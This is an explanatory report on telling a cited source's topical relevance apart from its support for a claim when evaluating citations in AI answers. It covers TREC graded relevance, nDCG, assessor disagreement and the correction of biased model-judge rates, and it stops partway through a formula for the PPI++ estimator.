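# Telling source validity from source relevance when evaluating the citations in AI answers

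## What it means for a source to be relevant and for it to support a claim

Many AI systems now give *grounded answers*, in which a sentence is followed by a link to a page that should support it. Anyone evaluating such an answer has to check two different things about each citation: whether the source is about the right subject and whether it supports the sentence. Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, has measured closeness of subject since the 1950s and has good tools for it, but those tools work less well for checking whether a source supports a sentence.

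### One claim, four passages

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant whether a heart drug keeps patients out of hospital. The answer includes the sentence "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30% in a 2021 trial," followed by four citations.

| Passage | What is in it | Relation to the claim | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results passage | The 2021 trial's result: 30% fewer admissions | Supports | No known problem |
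| Design passage | How the trial was set up, with no result | Neither supports nor contradicts | No known problem |
| 13% passage | A fall of 13% in the same trial | Contradicts | No known problem |
| Retracted paper | A fall of 30%, in a paper the journal later withdrew | Supports | Fails |

*Relevance* is how well a source bears on a particular question or claim, so a judgement of relevance should name which one. All four passages are relevant to both the question (does the drug keep people out of hospital?) and the claim (30%, in a 2021 trial). *Support* is narrower. A passage supports a claim when its content bears the claim out, and *contradicts* it when the two cannot both be true. The design passage does neither, so it is a *topically adjacent source*. A passage that gave the 30% figure but no date for the trial would offer *partial support*. *Reliability* is whether a source exists,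 is sound and is still in force, regardless of what it is cited for.

A measure of topical closeness is unlikely to identify which passages in this set support the claim, because the 13% passage could match the claim word for word except for one number.

A source can also support a claim without being relevant to the question. Suppose the question had been how a hospital could free up beds next winter. The results passage doesn't mention beds or winter, so it is a poor topical match, but it still fully supports the sentence about the drug. If the question had been whether the drug is safe for people with kidney disease, the passage would still fully support the sentence about admissions, but that sentence wouldn't answer the question.

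The same is true of real documents. The 2025 round of TREC, the yearly retrieval evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included a question about sport's effects on society, covering athletes' pay, inclusion, business and several other topics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) shows a web page on college scholarships, racial integration and big business in sport that was rated 4 out of 4 for relevance to this question. The same page was rated "No Support" for an answer sentence about COVID-19 disrupting training and sponsorships. It was rated "Full Support" for a sentence that largely restated the question, saying roughly that sport's impact is multi-faceted and includes pay, inclusion, culture and business.

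A source can also support a claim that is false. As written, the results passage and the 13% passage cannot both be right about the trial (perhaps one comes from an interim analysis), but an assessor who sees only the results passage is correct to mark the claim as supported.

### Two uses of "valid"

People use the word "valid" to describe both a source itself and its support for a claim. In *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of 56,381 papers, a citation is valid if the cited work exists and its details are right; 1.07% of the papers had at least one citation that failed. All four drug-trial passages, including the one from the retracted paper, could pass that test. *RWGBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written related-work sections, uses "validity" to mean that a cited paper supports the sentence around it. *Re$^2$Math* (2026), in which models look for a theorem that justifies a step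 in a proof, combines the two meanings by requiring a valid output to have both an admissible source and a theorem sufficient for the step. Its source check establishes only that the theorem is in the source, not that the theorem is true.

From here on, *source validity* means whether a source is adequate evidence for the claim it is cited for. It has two parts, support and reliability. When only one part is at issue, we refer to that part by name.

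Other fields make much the same split under other labels. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, separately judges existence, fidelity (whether the report describes the source faithfully, with its conditions and exceptions) and applicability, which requires the source to support the local claim "rather than merely sharing the same topic". Existence belongs to reliability as defined above, and the other two are aspects of support. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) covers source relationships that raise questions about disclosure, and records support in a separate field so that factual failures are not confused with failures of context.

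Checking that a cited paper exists is the easiest of these checks, but many bad citations pass it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations with real identifiers from three models. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in the remaining 15.9%. A second model judged 10.6% to be the wrong paper, so the exact figure depends on the judge, but either figure means that several hundred citations pointed to real papers that don't support the claim.

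How to grade the failures is a further choice. *SemanticCite* (2025) has one "unsupported" label for claims absent from the source and claims the source contradicts, which would put the design passage and the 13% passage in the same bin. RWGBench's scoring separates them, but in a strange way. It uses *entailment*, the relation in which a careful reader of one text would conclude that another is true, and gives 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral. The design passage would therefore collect half a mark for support it does not provide. (The benchmark also reports topical relevance separately, as a "necessary but insufficient" signal, which seems exactly right and makes the half mark harder to understand.)

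It is useful to count sources that contradict a claim separately from sources that don't address it. *MagTrace* (2026) tests models that state the magnetic order of materials and cite papers for it. Among citations with an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of 122 cases (17%) when the model answered without searching, and in 65 of 1,274 (5%) when it searched once. Most of the abstracts cited after a search supported the claim, and the rest more often covered a related topic without addressing the claim than contradicted it. At least in this field, then, searching was associated with a much lower rate of contradiction, and most of the remaining unsupportive citations were relevant to the topic but not to the claim.

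### How an answer gets its citations

When a citation in an AI answer fails to support its sentence, the cited passage will still tend to be on a related subject, because these systems select passages largely by similarity. A search component retrieves passages similar to the question, a language model uses them to write an answer, and the model or a later program attaches passages to sentences. Some systems instead write the answer first and then look for passages that resemble it. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* and point out that the passage with the highest similarity score is not necessarily the most faithful evidence.

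Even datasets built for testing citations contain sources that are relevant but don't support an answer. Yeginbergen and colleagues discarded roughly 350 examples from ASQA and 500 from ExpertQA, two sets of questions paired with documents for answering them, because the documents gave general background but no explicit evidence. One question was who won the Battle of Philippi in the American Civil War, and its document was a short notice on Thomas Morris, a railroad executive who served the Union as a brigadier general. Morris was at the battle, but the notice doesn't mention it.

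The same team had a language model score citations from 1 to 5 on whether they support the claim and, separately, on whether they are relevant to it. On average, support scored slightly higher than relevance. This is odd, because a passage that supports a claim can hardly be irrelevant to it. Perhaps the model scored relevance to the user's question instead. Instructions to a judge have to state what the source should be relevant to.

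### Kinds of relevance, and Cooper's definition by inference

Information scientists noticed this long ago. For Saracevic (2007), whose review covers three decades of work on the notion, relevance always involves a "to", stated or implied. It is a relation between information on one side and some context on the other, along some property, and different choices of context and property give different kinds of relevance. He lists five:

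- System relevance relates a query to whatever the search algorithm returned or failed to return for it.
- Topical relevance relates the subject of the query to the subject of the document. The test is aboutness.
- Cognitive relevance relates the document to what the user already knows. A cardiologist who ran the trial learns nothing from the results passage.
- Situational relevance, or utility, relates it to the task at hand, such as deciding whether a hospital should buy the drug.
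- Affective relevance relates it to the user's goals, motives and feelings.

Saracevic's five kinds of relevance do not include support, which is a relation between a passage and a sentence written on the basis of it. The omission is reasonable, since the systems he had in mind only returned documents, and people did the writing.

One older definition does come close. In 1971 W. S. Cooper proposed that relevance itself could be a matter of inference, and called the result *logical relevance*. Take a yes-or-no question and turn it into a statement r and its negation. A stored sentence s is relevant if it belongs to some set of stored sentences M that entails r (or entails not-r), and M without s no longer does. In symbols, following Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*:

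$$\text{Relevant}(s, r) \iff \exists M\,\big(s \in M \;\wedge\; M \models r \;\wedge\; M \setminus \{s\} \not\models r\big)$$

with the same condition for not-r. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is.

For example, let r be "the drug cut the rate of hospital admission by 30%", and suppose the design passage states that 1,000 patients took the drug and 500 took a placebo. Another sentence in the collection gives the raw counts of patients admitted to hospital, 140 on the drug and 100 on the placebo. Together, these give admission rates of 14% and 20%, which is a cut of 30%. Neither is enough alone, and the raw counts by themselves even make the drug look worse than the placebo. The design passage is therefore logically relevant to r, although it doesn't support r when cited on its own. A sentence about the colour of the tablets is not relevant, because r follows from the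 other two without it.

The 13% passage is logically relevant too, because it entails not-r. Cooper's relation therefore covers whatever an argument for or against the claim needs, whereas support requires the cited passage itself to establish the claim. Later researchers built the formal account of attribution on entailment, keeping Cooper's basic idea but dropping much of the rest.

Mizzaro describes Cooper's logical relevance as topicality, which seems too simple for present purposes. "The manufacturer paid for the 2021 trial" is on topic but is not part of a proof that admissions fell by 30% or that they did not. Others thought Cooper's definition was too strict. In 1973, Patrick Wilson argued that relevance needs probability and inductive logic as well as deduction, and that it depends on the user's goals and existing information. On that view, evidence that two similar drugs each cut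 admissions by about 30% would presumably be relevant because it makes the claim more likely, though it would still be a poor citation for the claim.

In 1973 Cooper himself argued that search systems should be judged by utility rather than logical relevance. By his account, utility depends on accuracy, credibility, recency and authorship, among other things. These factors make up much of what this report calls reliability, and the retracted paper would fall short on them.

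### Judging and counting

Retrieval evaluation has mostly used topical similarity to approximate relevance. Voorhees lists this as one of the field's working assumptions in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of NIST lecture slides. She also notes the standard objection that a document can be on topic without being useful, and replies that the goal is to compare systems, for which an abstraction is enough.

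Such comparisons use a *test collection*, which classically consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of questions, and a list of labels recording which documents are relevant to which question (Sanderson, 2010, *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*). An *assessor* is a person who assigns the labels, and a *model judge* is a language model that does the same job. For Cranfield II, an influential collection from the early 1960s with 1,400 documents and 221 questions, students checked every document against every question. No one can do that for millions of web pages, so assessors now judge only a *pool*, which organisers form by merging the top results, say the first 100, from each participating system.

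For grounded answers, *citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence, and *citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations support. Upadhyay and colleagues use a weighted version, with 1 for full support and 0.5 for partial support. In their example, an answer has one sentence with a partly supporting citation, one with a fully supporting citation, and one with no citation. Precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. If the system dropped the partly supporting citation, precision would rise to 1 and recall would fall to 0.33, so either score alone is easy to inflate. Neither score measures a source's reliability, so the retracted paper gets full marks on both.

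Two more statistics deal with the judges. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two judges agree on labels beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) the rate expected by chance. In the worked example from *Assessing relevance*, a section of a 2008 textbook, two judges agree on 370 of 400 documents, a rate of 0.925. But both call most documents relevant, so chance alone would give 0.665, and kappa is 0.776. By the textbook's rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is good, 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and lower values make a doubtful basis for an evaluation.

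*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings, typically of the same systems under two sets of labels. It equals the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If one judge's labels rank four systems A, B, C, D and another's rank them A, B, D, C, five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Two judges can put systems in the same order (a high tau) while disagreeing on many individual labels (a low kappa). This can happen, for example, when one judge is too generous to every system by about the same amount. The disagreement matters little to someone choosing between two search engines, who only needs the ranking. It matters more to a reader who wants to know whether the 30% figure is in the cited paper, because that reader relies on a single label.

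## Graded relevance: re-judging TREC documents on a four-point scale

A single label can also leave out a lot about a document. In TREC's main retrieval task of the 1990s, assessors had only two labels, relevant and not relevant. They judged each document against a *topic*, a written statement of what someone wants to know. Under the working definition in NIST's *Data* (2000), a web page about these labels, a document is relevant if an assessor writing a report on the topic would use any information from it, "regardless of how small the piece is". One sentence about the topic was enough, according to Järvelin and Kekäläinen's *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002).

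A low threshold suits someone writing a report, who would rather skim a barely relevant document than miss a useful one, but it is less suited to someone who will read only three results. It also gives a search system the same credit for a passing mention as for a full treatment. In the heart-drug example, a news item noting that a trial of the drug had taken place would get the same credit as the passage with the trial's results.

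### What the second set of assessors found

To find out how many of TREC's relevant documents were thin in this way, Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, had documents on 38 topics judged again. Six master's students in information studies went through 5,737 documents, which included the ones NIST's assessors had called relevant and about 5% of the ones they had called irrelevant. The students saw the two groups mixed together and did not know how many documents came from each. They used four grades:

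- Irrelevant (0): the document has no information about the topic.
- Marginally relevant (1): the document only points to the topic, and has nothing in it beyond what the topic statement already contains.
- Fairly relevant (2): the document adds something to the topic statement but is not exhaustive. If the topic has several subthemes, the document covers only some of them.
- Highly relevant (3): the document treats the topic exhaustively, covering all or most of its subthemes.

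Järvelin and Kekäläinen, who used these labels in their own experiment, give the counts.

| New grade | Relevant according to TREC | Irrelevant according to TREC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | 691 (25.0%) | 2,780 (93.8%) |
| 1, marginally relevant | 1,004 (36.2%) | 134 (4.5%) |
| 2, fairly relevant | 724 (26.1%) | 40 (1.3%) |
| 3, highly relevant | 353 (12.7%) | 11 (0.4%) |
| Total | 2,772 | 2,965 |

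Of the 2,266 documents that the students judged relevant to any degree, 1,138 were only marginally relevant, which is the "about 50%" that Sormunen reports. The left-hand column shows that 61% of the documents TREC counted as relevant either had nothing on the topic or contained no information beyond the topic statement, and only about one in eight was highly relevant.

The exact shares are open to some doubt. MacFarlane (2002) records in *Review of SIGIR 2002* that when Sormunen presented the work at SIGIR, the field's main conference, the audience strongly criticised it because the assessors were looking at documents already known to be relevant. The students didn't know which documents those were, so they can't simply have copied the earlier labels. But nearly half of the documents they judged were relevant by TREC's standard, compared with roughly one in twenty in the original pools.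 Seeing so many relevant documents could have made the students stricter, because a document with little relevant information may seem weaker beside better ones. The test for a marginal document is fairly concrete, though, since it asks only whether the document contains anything that the topic statement lacks, and this should limit the effect.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen take the 93.8% agreement on irrelevant documents as proof that the new labels are reliable, which seems too generous. The right-hand column is only a 5% sample. If the sample was random, its 51 fairly or highly relevant documents represent about 1,000 in the full pools, nearly as many as the 1,077 in the left-hand column. TREC's assessors may have accepted many documents of little relevance and also missed a fair number of good ones.

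### Discounted cumulative gain

Ordinary precision and recall only count documents as relevant or not relevant, so an evaluator has to reduce the grades to two classes before computing them. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), now a standard way to score search results, avoids this by converting each grade to a number of points.

The calculation starts from a ranked list. Replace the document at each rank *i* with its gain, G[*i*], which can simply be its grade. The running total of these gains is the cumulative gain, CG[*i*]. A reader is less likely to reach a document far down the list, so DCG divides the later gains by the logarithm of their rank:

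$$\text{DCG}[i] = \begin{cases} \text{CG}[i] & \text{if } i < b \\ \text{DCG}[i-1] + \dfrac{G[i]}{\log_b i} & \text{if } i \geq b \end{cases}$$

The base *b* stands for the reader's patience. With *b* = 2, the first two results count in full, the third counts for 1/1.585 of its gain, the fourth for 1/2 and the fifth for 1/2.322. With *b* = 10, the discount starts only after the tenth result.

Suppose two search systems each return five pages for the question about the heart drug. The first system finds five marginal pages, which mention that the drug might affect hospital admissions and go no further. The second puts a highly relevant page first and a fairly relevant page third, and its other three results are irrelevant. With binary labels, every page above grade 0 has a gain of 1, and the scores are:

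- Marginal list: 1 + 1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 + 1/2.322 = 3.56
- Mixed list: 1 + 0 + 1/1.585 + 0 + 0 = 1.63

The marginal list scores more than twice as high as the mixed list. If the gains are the grades themselves, the marginal list still scores 3.56, but the mixed list scores higher, at 3 + 0 + 2/1.585 = 4.26.

To compare scores across questions, evaluators divide DCG by the DCG of the best possible ordering of the relevant documents, which gives *normalised* DCG, or nDCG. If these seven relevant pages are the only ones in the collection, the ideal top five has grades 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and a DCG of 6.56. The table also includes a steeper set of gains that Järvelin and Kekäläinen tried, in which a highly relevant document counts as much as a hundred marginally relevant ones.

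| Gains for grades 0, 1, 2, 3 | nDCG of the marginal list | nDCG of the mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (binary) | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

So with binary labels, five pages that tell the reader nothing new get a perfect score. The size of the mixed list's lead also depends on the choice of gains. It is modest in the table's second row and enormous in the third. Järvelin and Kekäläinen concede that any particular choice is "inherently quite arbitrary", but argue that treating all relevant documents as equal is also arbitrary and harder to justify, so an evaluator should try several sets of gains and see whether the conclusion holds.

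They did this with five *runs* from TREC-7 (a run is one system's ranked results for all the topics), using 20 of Sormunen's topics. With binary gains, runs D and E were almost tied on average nDCG, at 0.335 and 0.331. With the steep gains, D's lead widened to 0.279 against 0.247, and run A dropped from fourth place to last. Without the discount for rank, E came first under both sets of gains, so D's advantage came from ranking its good documents higher.

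The steep gains also made every system look further from ideal. With binary gains and no discount, a reader of the best run had to go through 30 documents to gain as much as from the first 10 in an ideal ranking. With steep gains, the same reader needed 35 documents to match the ideal ranking's first five, and a reader of the worst run hadn't matched them after 100. Highly relevant documents were evidently harder to find than relevant ones in general. The differences between runs are less certain, because there were only 20 topics. D was significantly better than A with the steep gains in a Friedman test, which works on ranks, but an analysis of variance showed no significant differences at all.

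### Scoring by the best documents only

If marginal documents are the problem, an evaluator could count only the highly relevant ones. Search companies were asking for something similar. *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004) describes a meeting in April 2000 at which representatives of Google, AltaVista and other search engines told TREC researchers that most web searchers did not want a range of relevant information, and that relevance labels should have several levels. That year's TREC web track, which used a collection of 1.69 million pages, adopted three levels (not relevant, relevant and highly relevant), but its official scores remained binary. Assessors also picked the best page for each topic, and NIST's slide on the procedure, *Main Web Relevance Judgments*, left the meaning of "best" entirely to them.

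Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, used these labels to test whether the choice of relevant documents changes which systems look best. The runs ranked differently when only highly relevant documents counted, which suggests that some techniques are better at finding highly relevant pages and others at finding relevant pages in general. Hawking and Craswell add that Voorhees had expected the opposite result.

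However, counting only highly relevant documents made the evaluation less stable. Each topic has few such documents, so a system's score can depend on where it ranked two or three pages. The best-page labels were even less stable, because assessors often chose different pages and scores varied widely depending on whose choice Voorhees used. DCG was more stable, since it uses all the labels while giving the highest grade more weight. Evaluators still have to choose that weight. Voorhees tried weighting a highly relevant page from 1 to 1,000 times as heavily as a marginal one, and Järvelin and Kekäläinen note that the order of the systems changed with the weight.

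Some conclusions stayed the same when the scale changed. The web track aimed partly to learn whether links between pages help a system find relevant ones, and NIST's summary reports no significant benefit for any group, with or without extra weight for highly relevant pages. Assessors also disagree about grades, but *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which re-annotated a collection graded from 0 to 3, found that the order of the systems stayed much the same despite low agreement.

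### "On the topic but does not answer"

Many recent scales have a separate grade for documents that are on the topic but don't answer the question. The TREC 2025 track on grounded answers is a good example. Its questions are several sentences long, so language models first split each one into at most ten short sub-questions, which people then check and edit. (The track's own term is "sub-narratives".) The question about sport and society has nine, including athletes' pay, inclusion and advances in equipment. As Upadhyay and colleagues describe the scale, a passage's grade depends on how many of these it covers:

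| Grade | Name | What the passage offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | Nothing related to the question |
| 1 | Related | General information that answers no sub-question |
| 2 | Relevant | An answer to one sub-question |
| 3 | Highly Relevant | Answers to two or three |
| 4 | Perfectly Relevant | Answers to four or more |

A passage that is on the topic but does not answer the question gets grade 1, "Related". The nearest grade on Sormunen's scale is "marginally relevant", and TREC's old binary rule would have counted many such passages as relevant. The design passage from the heart-drug example, which gives no result, would probably get grade 1 for the question of whether the drug keeps people out of hospital.

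A separate grade lets an evaluator exclude these passages, but not every step of the evaluation does so. The track checks how complete an answer is by comparing it with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. In the automatic version of this step, language models draw the facts from every document graded 1 or higher, so a passage that answers no part of the question can still contribute to the list. The track ranks search systems using nDCG, which gives such a passage little credit.

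The top of the scale is also easy to misread, because the grade measures breadth, or how many sub-questions a passage answers. A passage that covers four of the nine sub-questions about sport is "Perfectly Relevant", although on Sormunen's scale it would be only fairly relevant, because it leaves out more than half of the subthemes. If a question had only three sub-questions, no passage could reach grade 4, however well it answered them. The grade also doesn't measure reliability. The track's example of a grade 2 passage comes from a company that sells help with essays, and includes the company's advertisement.

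Broad coverage helps someone who wants an overview of sport and society, but a citation has to support one particular sentence. The web page on college scholarships, integration and big business got its 4 for covering the popularity of different sports, business influence, athletes' pay and the impact on society. The claim that professional sportswomen earn less than sportsmen clearly falls under athletes' pay, but the page, as Upadhyay and colleagues print it, has nothing about women's earnings. Its only information on pay is that scholarships have grown and that college coaches earn as much as professional ones. The page is therefore topically adjacent to this claim, despite its top grade.

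Something similar happened with a real answer in the track. One of its sentences cited this page for the claim that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates and that racial inequality and representation remain critical concerns. The page received only "Partial Support" on the track's separate support scale. It mentions Robinson's entry into baseball and the continuing struggle with racism in soccer, which presumably covers part of the sentence, but it has little about representation today.

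A low grade can be just as misleading. Suppose the question about the heart drug had sub-questions on admissions, deaths, side effects and cost. The results passage answers only the first, so it would get a 2, while a review article that discussed all four in detail, without reporting the 2021 trial's figure, would get a 4. Under the track's instructions, model judges also take off one grade if a passage contains some unrelated material and two if it contains a lot. If the results passage came from a long page of hospital news, it could drop to 0 and still fully support the sentence about the 30% fall. A system that chose its citations by grade would cite the review article, and a reader who followed the link wouldn't find the 30% figure there.

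## Assessor disagreement: the TREC-4 experiment and what it permits

A document's grade also depends on who assigns it. The first retrieval test on record, in the early 1950s, collapsed for this reason. According to Saracevic, two groups with rival indexing methods each indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests and judged the results. Each group then reviewed the documents that only the other had accepted and changed its mind about some, but agreement still reached only 30.9%. Later test builders responded by using a single judge for each question. This avoids disagreement but leaves open whether another judge would have preferred a different system.

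### Three assessors for each topic

Voorhees examined this question with the TREC-4 collection in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), a study first presented in 1998. Each topic's author had already judged its pool of documents. Two more assessors then judged a sample of that pool, with up to 200 documents the author had judged relevant and up to 200 the author had judged not relevant. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part in all. The analysis covered 48 topics, because one of the new assessors found nothing relevant for a 49th.

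Voorhees measured agreement by *overlap*, the number of documents both assessors accept divided by the number at least one accepts. If two assessors each accept 100 documents and 59 of these are the same, the overlap is 59/141, or 0.42. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reanalyses her labels and gives the overlaps in the table below. The last three rows follow from its estimates for the whole pool.

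| Compared with the topic's author | First new assessor | Second new assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in the sample | 0.421 | 0.494 |
| Estimated overlap in the whole pool | 0.295 | 0.350 |
| Share of the author's relevant documents accepted | 51% | 62% |
| Share of the author's irrelevant documents rejected | 95% | 92% |
| Share of the pool accepted (author: 8.2%) | 9.0% | 12.6% |

The overlap is lower for the whole pool because the sample contained 91% of the documents that the original assessors had accepted but only 14% of those they had rejected. When a new assessor accepted a rejected document in the sample, that document represented about seven like it in the pool. Similarly, if a hand-checked sample of citations contains too many of one kind, raw agreement on the sample is a poor guide to agreement on the rest.

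Voorhees then ranked the TREC-4 runs many times by mean average precision, a score that rewards a run for putting relevant documents near the top. For each ranking, she chose one of the three assessors' labels for each topic. NIST reports that the average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.938. If the rankings covered the 33 runs that searched the full TREC-4 collection, about 16 of the 528 pairs of runs would switch order between two rankings, on average. Results were similar with other topics, measures and kinds of assessor, and with labels agreed by a group.

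Two earlier experiments had also found that changing the relevance labels had little effect on how systems ranked. *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation* (Lesk and Salton, 1969) compared two sets of labels for 1,268 abstracts and 48 queries, one from the people who wrote the queries and the other from subject experts. Three versions of a search engine ranked in the same order under both sets. *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* (Cleverdon) used three new sets of labels to rescore 19 ways of indexing the Cranfield II documents, and every new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.921 with the original.

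The result also holds, with some exceptions, for newer search systems. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, followed Voorhees's method on 43 topics from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track and got a tau between 0.88 and 0.90, again despite low agreement. (They list 0.890 for Voorhees's own study, lower than NIST's figure, perhaps because her study also covered TREC-6.)

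### Why the order survived

*Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) lists the explanations that Voorhees considered. Scores are averages over many topics, so a strange label on one topic has little effect. Disagreement is concentrated on borderline documents. Lesk and Salton had found that assessors disagreed mostly about documents far down the ranking, which contribute little to the score.

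These explanations work because the disagreement affects all systems about equally. This is likely in a test collection because each document has one label per topic, and that label applies to every run that retrieves the document. If a strict assessor rejects a borderline news story, every run that ranked it highly loses credit. When all runs lose about the same amount, the loss cancels out when they are compared.

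The effect of assessor disagreement doesn't cancel completely when systems are compared. Goldberg and colleagues report that Voorhees found two runs could swap ranks even when their mean average precision differed by as much as 10%. Parry and colleagues found larger movements among rankers built on large language models or trained on their output. Some runs using GPT-4o fell significantly in the ranking under the new labels, though they were more stable when they started from a better initial list of results. Parry and colleagues suspect that some recent systems have learned the preferences of the original assessors. If so, the original labels favour those systems, and comparing systems doesn't remove that advantage.

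The assessors also have to be similar enough. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge. Gold judges had written the topics and were experts in the search task, silver judges were experts in the task but had not written the topics, and bronze judges were neither. Agreement between the groups was low, but gold and silver labels still produced similar rankings of the systems, so silver judges could stand in for gold ones. Bronze judges were a riskier substitute because their labels produced somewhat different rankings.

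Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, simulated assessors with consistent faults. The averages were robust to these faults, but the ranking of systems could change a great deal. Liberal assessors, who accepted too much, disrupted the ranking, while conservative ones, who accepted too little, left it stable. An assessor who accepts any citation on the right subject is liberal in this sense.

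### From a ranking to a rate

Evaluations of citations usually report a rate as well as a ranking. A reader who learns that 80% of an assistant's citations support their sentences may use that number to decide how often to check them. The TREC-4 experiment does not justify this use. In her slides on evaluation, Voorhees herself calls the absolute score "not meaningful" because it changes with the assessor.

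The size of the distortion depends on two properties of the judge, who may be a person or a model. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly supporting citations that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of unsupportive citations that the judge rejects. The observed rate is then

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

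The first term counts good citations that the judge accepts, and the second counts bad citations that it wrongly accepts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this formula to show that a raw rate from a model judge is generally biased.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and two systems whose true rates of support are 60% and 80%:

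- True rate of 60%: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66
- True rate of 80%: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

The better system still comes first, but the judge scores the weaker one six points too high and the stronger one two points too low, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. In general, if the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.6 here. The order stays the same as long as J is above zero, which is a simple case of the TREC-4 result.

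The TREC-4 labels show that two assessors can find similar rates of relevance while disagreeing about many individual documents. If the topic authors' labels count as the truth, the first new assessor missed relevant documents amounting to 4.0% of the pool and wrongly accepted others amounting to 4.8%. These errors nearly cancel, so the assessor's rate of 9.0% is close to the topic authors' 8.2%, even though the topic authors had judged about half of the documents this assessor accepted to be irrelevant. The second assessor missed 3.1% and wrongly accepted 7.5%, which produced a rate about 1.5 times the topic authors'.

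### When the errors depend on the system

We have less reason to expect the same labeling errors on every system with citations than with search results. Two search engines often return the same document for a topic, so an error in its label affects both. AI assistants rarely attach the same passage to the same sentence, so nearly every citation label affects only one system. The errors then cancel only if the judge makes them at the same rate for both systems.

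Suppose system A has a true rate of 60% and system B has a true rate of 55%. A's bad citations are mostly off topic, and the judge rejects 90% of them. B's bad citations are on a related topic, like the passage describing how the heart-drug trial was set up, and the judge rejects only half of them. For both systems, the judge accepts 90% of the good citations, a sensitivity of 0.9.

| System | True rate | Specificity | Good citations accepted | Bad citations accepted | Observed rate |
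|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 × 60% = 54% | 0.1 × 40% = 4% | 58% |
| B | 55% | 0.5 | 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% | 0.5 × 45% = 22.5% | 72% |

B now leads by 14 points, although its citations are worse. B overtakes A once the judge's specificity on B's citations falls below about 0.81. A larger test set doesn't correct the order, because it only makes the two wrong rates more precise.

A developer could cause this unintentionally. A better search component finds passages closer to the subject, so even the citations that don't support their claims will be closer to it. A judge who confuses topic with support will then accept more of them, and part of the measured improvement in support would be an improvement in topical relevance.

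Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, though with a model judge marking answers to exam-style biology questions rather than citations. The language model Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with the confidence interval for the difference entirely below zero. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

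### Correcting a rate from a hand-checked sample

If an evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula can run backwards. The result is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from the screening of populations for disease:

$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a careful assessor labels a random sample of the citations that the judge has already labelled. Sensitivity is the share the judge accepted among the citations the assessor finds supportive, and specificity is the share it rejected among the rest. The correction gives (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 60% for system A and (0.72 − 0.5)/0.4 = 55% for system B, which restores the true order, with A ahead of B.

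This works only with a separate sample for each system. If the evaluator mixed equal numbers of citations from A and B, the pooled specificity would be about 0.69, and the corrected rates would be 46% for A and 69% for B. The correction would widen the false lead from 14 points to about 24. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction likewise widened the false deficit from 12.7 points to 33.

Separate samples add sampling error, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the evaluator hand-checks 100 of B's citations. About 45 of them are bad, so the specificity is estimated from only about 45 labels, and the small denominator of 0.4 magnifies any error in it. Even if the judge has labelled so many citations that the 72% is exact, the corrected rate has a standard error (the typical size of the error from sampling) of about 10 points. The evaluator could do better by ignoring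 the judge and reporting the share of the 100 citations that the assessor found supportive, which has a standard error of about 5 points. For system A, where the judge is good, the correction has a smaller standard error than the hand labels alone, but only by about a point.

A method called PPI++ deals with this more gracefully. It starts from the rate in the hand-checked sample and uses the judge only to adjust for a lucky or unlucky draw:

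$$\text{estimate} = \text{hand rate} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's rate on all citations} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

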